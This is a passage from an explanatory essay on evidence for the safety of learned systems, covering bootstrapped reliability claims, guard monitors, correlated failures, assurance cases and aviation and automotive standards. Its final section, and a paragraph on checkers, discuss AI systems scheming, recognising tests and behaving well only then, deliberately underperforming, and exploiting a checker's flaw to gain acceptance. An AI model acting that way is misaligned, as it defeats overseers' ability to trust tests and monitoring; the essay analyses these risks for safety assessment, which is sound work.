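0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

per flight. Almost all of this comes from the chance that the certification was mistaken, so making the good types ten times safer would hardly change it. A few hundred safe flights would, because a type with a 1 in 100 chance of an accident would be unlikely to complete them.

### Letting each year vouch for the next

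Aviation's target is one failure in a billion hours, but those hours are spread over the life of a whole fleet, and nobody needs a guarantee for all of them on the first day. *Bootstrapping* uses each period of safe operation to support a claim about the next. This helps when a method only multiplies what a test can support by ten, which makes the full target look out of reach.

In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the few machines in service in the first year run for a total of 100,000 hours. Given the prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing is enough to support a claim about that year. If the year passes safely, the engineers have 110,000 hours of clean operation and can make the same claim about the next 1.1 million hours. Each stage multiplies the total by eleven, so five stages take it from 10,000 hours to 1.6 billion.

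The chance of failure at each stage is at most 3.6 per cent. For a system that has passed its test, the chance of any failure over all five stages is at most 5 per cent, if the original 95 per cent was justified. This is less than five times the limit for one stage because each stage's limit assumes a different worst failure rate, and a system can't have all of them.

A growing fleet uses up its evidence faster. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, consider a company that wants a 95 per cent chance of no accident and starts with 92 per cent confidence that its vehicles have no dangerous faults. Its record then supports about five times as much driving again. With a constant number of vehicles, one safe year supports five more. But if the company adds vehicles at a steady rate from zero, the total driving after *t*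 years grows in proportion to *t*². Six times as much driving in total then takes only √6 times as long, so the record supports another

(√6 − 1)*t* = 1.45*t*

years, or about seventeen months after the first year. If the company doubled production after five years, the period that its record covers would fall from 7.2 years to 5.8. A manager can use such figures to decide how quickly to expand.

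Bloomfield and Rushby report that Philip Koopman criticises bootstrapping when it is based only on tests and accumulating experience, but accepts it when justified confidence in the design comes first. The top row of the table supports his criticism, since a clean record without prior confidence guarantees nothing.

His other objection is that early users bear more risk than later ones. In the example, the guaranteed limit for the first year is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, more than 300 times aviation's figure, and it falls by a factor of eleven at the next stage. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that early users are worse off but consider this ethically sound, because the risk in each period is low enough for the exposure in that period. They compare it to the British practice of showing that a risk is tolerable at the start and then reducing it. Their reply seems fair as long as someone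 other than the manufacturer decides what is tolerable.

Bootstrapping also assumes that the future will resemble the past, and software updates threaten that assumption most directly. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes research on carrying evidence across an update when engineers can argue that the change was an improvement. The benefit of reusing old evidence may be small. In a numerical example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a self-driving car moves to a new area and completes 200 driving scenarios there without a failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area raises the guaranteed confidence only from 0.844 to about 0.899. Further scenarios from the old area would add little, because engineers' prior beliefs about the car and the new area limit how high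 the confidence can go.

### What could a learned component start with?

Nobody could claim 95 per cent confidence that a pedestrian detector has no faults, because tests show that such detectors miss people. Bishop and colleagues do not expect substantial confidence that cars on public roads are free of faults. They are more hopeful about vehicles with simple tasks in protected places, such as an autonomous crane in a factory. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) likewise treats the failures of self-driving cars so far as a reason to assume a failure rate above zero and aim for "safe enough" instead of perfect.

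Engineers can make a weaker claim, for example that they are 95 per cent confident the detector misses no more than one person in a million, but they then lose the guarantee that holds however long the detector is used. A detector that misses exactly one person in a million has only a 5 per cent chance of getting 3 million people right. Such a prior therefore gives almost no information about whether the detector will miss somebody over a few months in a large city.

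A strong enough belief that the failure rate is low reduces the testing needed. Bishop and colleagues cite a conservative Bayesian calculation that cuts Kalra and Paddock's requirement of 275 million miles without a death to 69 million. The lower figure applies to people who are already 90 per cent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than the average American driver. It is hard to see where such confidence would come from. The sources Bishop and colleagues list include laboratory tests of the learned components, simulated driving, closed-track trials and comparisons with similar systems. Most of these are themselves tests, and engineers would have to show that each resembles real driving. Proofs about trained networks help little, because they mostly cover slight changes to particular images.

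As a partial solution, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) recommends pairing the learned system with a separate safety system that uses no machine learning and can prevent accidents by itself. Engineers could verify the safety system by conventional methods, so the strong prior confidence would be in that system instead of the learned one.

### A simple component that can overrule a learned one

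Engineers call such a safety system a *guard* or monitor. It watches the learned system and takes control when a safety limit is reached. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. A neural network may fly the aircraft in any way within the block. A conventional navigation system tracks its position, and a conventional guidance system turns it back if it approaches the edge. The safety claim then depends on the navigation and guidance systems, which engineers know how to verify, and the network could be entirely wrong without endangering anyone outside the block.

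Nuclear power stations have several layers of this kind. One system runs the plant efficiently, another intervenes if the plant drifts towards its limits, and a third shuts it down. Only the shutdown system has to meet the full safety target. The other two matter because they help keep emergency shutdowns rare, and those are expensive and disruptive.

The braking rule proved earlier would make a good guard for a learned driving system. But the guard needs the gap as an input, and if it gets the gap from the network's list of nearby objects, its calculation will also leave out any person the network missed.

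The guard could have its own radar and conventional software that reacts to anything solid, which would be easier to verify but cruder. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, the learned system recognises a cardboard box on the road and prepares to drive over it, but the guard detects an unidentified obstruction and brakes hard. A car that did this often would be unpleasant to ride in and dangerous to the traffic behind it. Braking also does not address every hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which existing emergency braking systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against cars crossing from the side at intersections.

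Still, a crude guard can be useful when recognition fails. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then switched back and forth between classifying her as a vehicle, "other", a bicycle and unknown, and never correctly predicted her path. A car travelling at 20 metres per second is 112 metres away at that point and needs only 35 metres to stop on a dry road. A guard that reacted to any object near the car's path, without classifying it, might have had time to act.

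Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guarding the main system with a second learned system and, as a last resort, a conventional emergency brake. The second system would have its own perception of the road and would handle most of the main system's mistakes smoothly, for instance by changing lanes. As in a power station, this middle layer only has to keep emergency stops rare, and the main safety claim does not rest on it. But when both learned systems fail, the design can be no safer than the brake, and Bloomfield and Rushby concede that in a car the brake covers only some of the hazards.

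### Why failure rates do not multiply

Two learned systems could make up for this if they rarely failed together. If each misses one person in 10,000, both will miss the same person only once in 100 million, but only if their failures are independent.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment shows how badly that assumption can fail. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs that each had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the same million randomly generated inputs.

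The programs were good individually. Six never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1 per cent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas little more than a hundred such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once. Failures coincided because some inputs were harder than others, for instance those in which three points lay on a straight line, and the students, who had not copied from one another, made different mistakes on them.

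A small calculation shows how much hard cases matter. Suppose that one person in 1,000 is hard to see, perhaps because of a dark coat on an unlit road, and that each of two detectors misses a tenth of these people and nobody else. Each detector then misses one person in 10,000 overall. Even if their failures are independent among the hard cases, both miss the same person with probability

1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100,000

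which is a thousand times worse than multiplying the overall rates suggests.

The experiment used student programs for one small task, so its numbers do not transfer to cars, but the reason for the joint failures does. Bloomfield and Rushby mention an accident in San Francisco in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a Cruise robotaxi, which then dragged them along the road. They doubt that any set of test cases would have included this accident, so a second detector would probably have been no better equipped to handle it than the first. They have little doubt that using different components makes a system more reliable, but, like Butler and Finelli, they see no feasible way to confirm that the components fail independently.

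In 2012 Bev Littlewood and John Rushby showed that engineers can sometimes multiply after all, if the guard is simple enough to be free of faults. Suppose the main system fails at most once in 10,000 demands, and engineers are 99 per cent confident that the guard has no faults. In the worst case, a faulty guard fails every time the main system does. The chance that both fail on a given demand is then at most

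10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶

This argument multiplies a failure rate by a degree of doubt about the guard's design, so it does not require two failure rates to be independent. It could apply to the geofenced aircraft, but not to a car whose guard uses learned perception, because nobody can be 99 per cent confident that the perception has no faults.

### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks, a checker can verify an answer without any information about the outside world. It is hard to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051, but if a learned system proposes 83 and 97, anyone can check the answer by multiplying them. If the checker is sound, any answer it accepts is right, even if the learned system guessed or is completely untrustworthy.

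In formal mathematics, too, finding a proof can take years, while checking one in Lean is mechanical. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased AI system (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

If a manuscript in this collection has a Lean proof, a mathematician needs to check that the formal theorem matches the claim in the text and that its definitions are the usual ones. She also has to trust Lean's kernel, which had a serious flaw as recently as July. If there is no formal proof, she has to follow the whole argument herself or rely on the reputation of the system that wrote it, which can produce hundreds of papers faster than specialists can read them. The system's success on the checked theorems is some evidence about the unchecked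 ones, but mistakes may be most likely in the results that were hardest to formalise.

A checker also has to withstand repeated attempts to get a faulty answer accepted. If it wrongly accepts one faulty answer in 1,000, at random, it will almost certainly reject any single one, but an AI system that keeps trying has a 63 per cent chance of success within 1,000 faulty attempts. If the checker has a systematic flaw, a system rewarded for acceptance may learn to exploit it every time. The error rate that engineers measure on ordinary mistakes therefore understates the risk from a system that keeps searching for answers the checker will accept.

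Checkable outputs suit tasks that have a precise specification, such as proofs and some kinds of program. They help less with perception, because when a network detects nobody in the road, a checker has no calculation that would confirm the result. Finding any person the network missed would take another detector.

### Putting proofs and tests into one calculation

Engineers usually have several kinds of evidence about the same machine, such as a proof about one part, a manufacturer's specification for another and test results for the rest. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines these into a single limit on how often the whole system fails.

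Users divide the system into components and write a *contract* for each, stating what the component guarantees and under what conditions. They can support a contract with a Lean proof, with tests in a simulator, or with an assumption, which the tool records so that readers of the final argument can see it. The tool then combines the results. For example, if the contract for a car's perception holds in at least 96 per cent of situations, and the contract for its brakes in at least 99 per cent, both hold in at least

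0.96 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.95

or 95 per cent. This is true however the failures are related, so the calculation avoids the mistake that Knight and Leveson exposed. The tool does assume that the pieces of evidence themselves are independent. If each limit holds with 99.9 per cent confidence, the combined one holds with 99.9% × 99.9%, or about 99.8 per cent.

Vin and colleagues tried the tool on a simulated car that must keep a minimum distance from the car ahead. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a learned camera system, and uses the middle reading. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, the camera cannot make the middle reading inaccurate. If the radar reads 50.2 metres and the laser 49.8, the middle reading is between 49.8 and 50.2 even if the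 camera reads 500. The researchers proved this property in Lean, along with the rule that the controller brakes when the measured distance is too small.

Both conditions held in 35 per cent of the situations, so the researchers did not need to test the distance measurement there and could do all their testing on the other 65 per cent. After eight hours of simulation, they could show with 99.8 per cent confidence that the car kept its distance in at least 94.59 per cent of situations. Without the manufacturers' guarantees, eight hours of simulation gave a minimum of 91.55 per cent, which the combined method passed within 15 minutes.

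Their other example is a drone flying along a wall in the wind. The proofs covered 53 per cent of the situations, and the guaranteed success rate after eight hours was 99.81 per cent, compared with 99.61 per cent from testing alone. The researchers spent a long time writing the car's proofs by hand, but an AI coding assistant wrote the drone's in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the theorems from the contracts and has Lean check the proofs, so the assistant could not substitute easier theorems.

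This division of the evidence also helps with updates. If the carmaker retrains the camera network, the proof about the middle reading is still valid because it does not depend on the camera. The carmaker has to rerun only the tests in the remaining situations.

The results fall far short of what a real car needs. A guarantee of 94.59 per cent allows for failure in one situation in 18, and more simulation could not raise it above 99 per cent, because the researchers assumed that the brakes were only 99 per cent reliable. The guarantee also applies only to the simulated car, and Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. They assumed that the sensor makers' guarantees were correct. Most importantly for a learned system, they represented the camera's output as the true distance plus a small random error. A real camera network can fail to detect the car ahead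 altogether, and the simulation does not include that kind of failure.

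## What regulators and developers accept as evidence

A developer who combines proofs, tests and manufacturers' guarantees for a real car has to explain why they are enough together. In many industries, developers do this in an assurance case, which states *claims* about the system, gives *evidence* for them, and presents an *argument* connecting the two.

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby trace the idea of an assurance case to the 1970s. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the British government requires these cases for critical systems such as nuclear power plants.

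### An assurance case for the braking car

Suppose the main claim is that, on dry roads at up to 72 km/h, the car stops before it reaches a person standing in clear view ahead. A short case for it might look like this.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| If the brakes engage within half a second and slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, 50 metres is enough | The invariant proof | Proof |
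| The program orders braking before the reported gap falls below 50 metres | A proof about the code, with the threshold set at 52 metres | Proof |
| The brakes perform at least that well on dry roads | Track measurements, including worn tyres and full loads | Tests |
| The detector reports the person in time in at least 999 of 1,000 encounters | 3,000 independent encounters without a late report | Tests |
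| The test encounters resemble those in use | Specialists' comparison with driving records | Judgement |
| Nothing else could stop the car from braking in time | A search for other hazards | Judgement |
| One failure in 1,000 encounters is acceptable | None | Judgement |

Regulators are unlikely to accept the last claim. By the rule of three, showing that the system fails at most once in a million encounters would require 3 million encounters without a late report, and the two proofs would not reduce that number. The case also does not cover people who step out from behind a parked van, so the developers would need a separate claim about them.

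The sixth claim is easy to overlook, but without it the brakes, the program and the detector could all work as described and the car could still hit somebody for a reason nobody had listed. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step of the argument to be deductive, meaning that if the supporting claims are true, the main claim must be true. Developers therefore have to state that their list of hazards is complete and give evidence for it. If they can't do so early in a project, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a claim that reads "something missing here", so that nobody forgets the gap.

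### Trying to defeat the case

Developers write an assurance case in support of their own system, so they can easily overlook unfavourable evidence. To counter this, Bloomfield and Rushby propose searching for *defeaters*, reasons to doubt some part of the case. An *undercutting* defeater shows that the evidence doesn't establish the claim. For example, if the 3,000 encounters took place before the company changed the camera, they may reveal little about the new one. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a recording in which the detector picked up a child only at 30 metres.

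The developers must then show that the doubt is mistaken, change the system or the case to deal with it, or accept it openly as a remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby consider belief in the main claim justified once the developers have dealt with every doubt they found and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. They call this *indefeasibility*. It requires a thorough search for doubts but not certainty, and they suggest that developers also write a case for the opposite conclusion.

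They want developers to consider how well each piece of evidence separates a claim from its opposite. One measure compares the chance of seeing the evidence *e* if the claim *c* is true with the chance of seeing it if *c* is false:

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*))

The measure is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for useless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose a detector is claimed to work well at night, and the evidence is that it passed a test in daylight. A detector that works at night might pass the daylight test 95 per cent of the time, and one that doesn't might pass 90 per cent of the time. The measure is the difference between these rates divided by their sum, 0.05 / 1.85, or about 0.03. Engineers who were already 90 per cent confident in the claim would now be 90.5 per cent confident. Their confidence is high, but almost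 none of it comes from the test. If a working detector would pass a night test 95 per cent of the time and a bad one only 5 per cent, the measure for that test is 0.9 and the engineers' confidence rises from 90 to 99.4 per cent.

These probabilities are guesses. Bloomfield and Rushby usually recommend rating them as low, medium or high instead of calculating them. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate numerical measures of confidence to create an illusion of rigour. It proposes recording a written reason whenever somebody dismisses a defeater, so that reviewers can check the reasoning.

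An assurance case can fail badly when nobody seriously tries to defeat it. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case, finished the year before, was full of errors and had missed the danger. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for thirty years.

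*Certified Control* acknowledges that assurance cases lack the scientific basis of statistical testing, since confidence depends on how good the argument is and how well it convinces experts. But statistical testing doesn't take into account how a system works, so it can't be focused on the weakest parts of the design. When failures must be extremely rare, a regulator therefore has little choice but to judge an argument.

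### Recording where each figure came from

Shaw proposes a simpler record, which she calls a *credential*. For each property of a system, it gives the property's name, its value, how credible that value is and where that value came from. Her example is latency, the delay before a system responds.

| Value of the latency | Credibility | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10 milliseconds | 90% of the time | Requirement |
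| A probability distribution | High | Model prediction |
| 8 ± 2 milliseconds | High | Benchmark |
| 9 ± 5 milliseconds | Low | Observation |
| Risky interactions | Medium | Human judgement |

The benchmark result suggests that the system meets the requirement, but the observations do not rule out delays of up to 14 milliseconds. A single entry marked "passed" would hide that discrepancy. Because each value has a source, engineers can also find the entries to replace when the source changes. But a credential would only help people write an assurance case, not replace one, because it contains no argument about whether all the properties together make the system safe.

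Shaw also wants a "field guide" that compares assurance techniques by cost, coverage and the confidence they justify. Nobody has written it, and she presents it as an open challenge.

Credentials could cover data, which developers often neglect, as well as code. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The company first explained, in Shaw's paraphrase, that it had validated the code in February and released only data that night. A neural network's weights are also data, so checking only the code could miss everything the network has learned.

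### What aviation authorities ask for

DO-178C, the standard that regulators accept for aircraft software, has five levels, from A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. For level A, developers must meet 71 objectives. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes traceability as the central demand, meaning that developers connect the software's behaviour to documented requirements and show by testing that it satisfies each one.

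They also have to show that their tests have exercised the code thoroughly. For example, the rule "brake if the detector reports a person and the gap is below 52 metres, or if the driver presses the pedal" contains three conditions, which can be true or false in eight combinations. At level A, testers must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, and four well-chosen tests are enough for this rule.

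Such coverage reveals little about a neural network, because a single photograph may exercise nearly every line of the program that runs it. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, the two standards bodies writing rules for machine learning in aircraft, identifies the same gap in traceability. Engineers can trace a conventional program's source code back to a requirement, but nobody can do the same for an individual weight in a learned model, whose detailed design is produced by training.

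Their draft standard, ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, therefore adds requirements for data, training and performance. But the first edition covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also excludes any function above level C, and therefore any learned component that could cause a crash by itself. European and American guidance allows a level C failure once in 100,000 flight hours, which is 10,000 times as often as a failure that could destroy the aircraft.

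SAE International and EUROCAE aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, after receiving about 1,800 comments on an earlier draft, but EUROCAE's work list gives a target of the end of December 2026. A second edition is meant to cover more methods, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

Europe's rules are also unfinished. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, published a proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025 and new draft guidance in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments on the proposal closed in March and that the agency had yet to respond to them. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

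EASA wants applicants to state the range of conditions in which a system should work, and to show that their data represent those conditions. They must also test whether its neural network works on new cases and withstands disturbances, and watch for declining performance after the system enters service. Most of this evidence is empirical. AI must not lower the safety expected in aviation, and EASA asks for more evidence when people rely more heavily on the system. A tool may need no qualification of its own if somebody checks its output fully and independently.

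### What carmakers have to show

Carmakers follow several standards because each one covers a different way for a car to become dangerous. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers grade each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. For the highest grade, the standard sets a target of less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, but only for random hardware failures. For software, the standard relies on development methods and tests, and it recommends formal verification but doesn't require it, even at the highest grade.

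ISO 26262 doesn't fully cover failures that occur while every part works as designed, such as a detector missing a pedestrian. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards caused by the limits of a function that is working properly. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles. Under this guidance, developers set safety requirements for the learned component, justify their choice of data, build an assurance argument and check after release that the argument still holds. ISO/PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue before experts have agreed on a full standard.

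UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products, written in large part by Philip Koopman. It calls for an assurance case covering the whole system. Developers must address each topic on a long list or explain why they left it out, and someone independent of the development team assesses the case. The company then monitors indicators that would show whether a claim in the case had become false, such as how often the detector registers people late. UL 4600 sets no number of test miles and no maximum crash rate, and companies choose whether to follow it.

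The United Nations rules have legal force in countries that apply them. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways and similar roads. An authority has to approve the design before sale, after an examination of the maker's safety documents and tests on tracks and public roads. One rule deals with a slower car that cuts in ahead. If *v* is the difference in speed, in metres per second, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is more than

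*v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

provided that the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds. With a difference of 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or 11.8 metres. This is the braking formula again, divided by speed, with a delay of 0.35 seconds and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. The regulation thus uses an explicit model to decide which collisions a car should avoid, and tests to find out whether it avoids them.

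UN negotiators have also drafted rules for automated driving in general, with a vote scheduled for June 2026. The draft combines a safety case, an audit of the company's safety management, physical tests and monitoring in use. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) likewise describes trust in automated driving as depending on stated operating conditions, tests of chosen scenarios, fallback behaviour and continued checks, as well as driving performance.

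### The dispute over self-certification

Under a 1966 US law, carmakers certify that their own new vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the government can test the vehicles, investigate defects and order recalls. No federal standard specifies how well an automated system must drive. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) says that under this system, regulators mainly oversee computer faults by reacting to incidents on the road.

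In *System Design in the Era of IoT* (2018), Sifakis warned that commercial pressure could lead authorities to accept self-certified autonomous systems "without any conclusive evidence about their trustworthiness". Four years later, he and Harel wrote that self-certification should be only a stopgap. They contrasted it with the traditional certification of critical systems, in which independent agencies require conclusive evidence based on explicit models.

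The traditional system is less strict than that contrast suggests, though the contrast is partly right. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, lets developers replace some tests with proofs. Airbus has done so, but most developers meet the standard's objectives with reviews and tests. Meeting those objectives does not establish a failure rate for the software. Certification is also not fully independent. American regulators let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft later crashed after faulty sensor readings triggered their flight-control software.

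The objection also combines the question of who should judge the evidence with that of what evidence is good enough. An independent agency can accept test results, as the UN rules show, and a company could certify itself based on a proof. Sifakis and Harel have a strong argument about the first question, because a company that profits from selling a car has a reason to overlook its faults. Their demand for conclusive evidence is harder to defend for a whole self-driving car, since they concede that only simulation and testing can validate one.

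American regulators have answered that setting detailed standards too early could hold back a technology that may save lives, or lock in requirements that soon become obsolete. In January 2025 they proposed a voluntary programme in which independent assessors would review companies' safety processes. This would partly address Sifakis's objection, but a company that expected a bad review could decline to join.

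Some developers of self-driving vehicles say they do not rely on mileage alone. Waymo has published the method behind its safety case, which covers the vehicle's design and driving behaviour as well as its record in service. Aurora, which makes self-driving lorries, published the structure of its own case and announced that it had completed the case before starting driverless deliveries in Texas in 2025. Outsiders can check a published structure for missing hazards. But they can't judge whether the evidence supports the claims without seeing it, and neither company has published all of it.

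Waymo's low injury rate is good evidence that its cars reduce harm on the streets where they operate. If it were the only evidence, people would have to bear the risk while the company collected it. An independent review before launch could examine hazards that a fleet has not yet encountered.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of the most capable AI systems usually publish a *system card* with each release, which describes the system's abilities, the tests for dangerous uses and unwanted behaviour, and the safeguards. Nearly all the evidence about the system's behaviour comes from tests. Outside organisations run some of these tests, but the developer chooses most of them and decides whether the results are good enough.

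A system card can list results without explaining why they add up to safety. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four arguments that a safety case for AI could use:

- *inability*: the system cannot cause a catastrophe even if it tries
- *control*: safeguards would stop it
- *trustworthiness*: it could cause a catastrophe but will behave well
- *deference*: people can rely on a credible AI adviser that judges the system safe

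None of these arguments currently rests on a proof about how a large language model behaves. In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability case about scheming, which is when an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They used five tests of whether a system could get round oversight and eleven of how well it understood its own situation. The systems did poorly, and the researchers concluded that the systems were almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming. The test results are empirical, but inferring from them that the systems are harmless in use requires a judgement that the tests measure abilities scheming would require and that the systems were not deliberately doing badly.

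Evaluation awareness, a system's ability to recognise when it is being tested, is an obvious undercutting defeater for trustworthiness arguments because it weakens the link between passing tests and being safe. Suppose an unsafe system behaves well whenever it recognises a test and misbehaves in a tenth of other situations. If it recognises none of 100 tests, it has about 1 chance in 38,000 of passing them all, so a clean record is excellent evidence of safety. If it recognises 99 of them, it has a 90 per cent chance of passing them all, and the measure of evidential support that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend falls from nearly 1 to 0.05.

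*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a safety case as incomplete until its reviewers have dismissed every defeater (a reason the argument might be wrong) or accepted it as a remaining doubt. By that standard, a developer who cannot measure how often its system recognises that it is being tested should list that gap as a remaining doubt and rely more on safeguards that work even if the system is untrustworthy.

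Anthropic came close to a full safety case in October 2025, when it published a report on the risk that its Claude models might sabotage people's work. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It based this conclusion on the models' behaviour in tests, their limited ability to carry out complex sabotage unnoticed, and its own monitoring and security. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report and agreed with the overall conclusion, but not with every part of the argument. The main model covered, Claude Opus 4, had already been on sale for five months, so the report could not inform the decision to release it.

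In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases to be required before frontier training runs continue. This would move the decision much earlier, before the finished system exists to be tested. Developers would have to argue from smaller or partly trained systems, and from the computers and monitoring meant to contain the new one. They could prove some things about the containment, such as which programs can reach the network, but their forecasts of what the system will be able to do would still be empirical.

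### What developers do in practice

The standards set out what developers should do, but there is little public information about their actual practice. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people who had built autonomous systems or developed software from explicit models. Although the paper is recent, the survey took place between April and June 2019. It had 110 respondents who answered beyond the first question, and 40 per cent worked in the space industry, compared with 9 per cent in the car industry.

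Only 34 people answered the question about how they had checked autonomous components during development. Simulation-based testing accounted for 20 per cent, unit and integration testing for 19 per cent, manual reviews for 18 per cent, and automated analysis of an explicit model for 3 per cent. Respondents could choose several methods, so these figures may be shares of all answers rather than of respondents. Either way, simulation was about seven times as common as automated analysis.

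Automated analysis was rare even for the explicit models. Among 37 respondents, testing accounted for 30 per cent, simulation for 24 per cent and automated analysis for 10 per cent.

The survey had too few respondents, and too few from the car industry, to establish how common each method is today. But its results do count against the idea that proofs are scarce because neural networks are hard to analyse. Only 12 per cent of the autonomous components used machine learning. Most relied on methods such as written rules and planning programs, which engineers can analyse more easily. Many of the systems were also critical, with 45 per cent of respondents rating the possible consequences of failure as hazardous or catastrophic. Developers therefore seem to have preferred testing even where they had explicit models to analyse.

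One reason may be that they seldom had anything precise to prove. They wrote requirements in ordinary language more than twice as often as in a formal notation, and only 24 per cent of 41 respondents said their system had gone through certification. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues are repeating the survey to find out how practice has changed since 2019.
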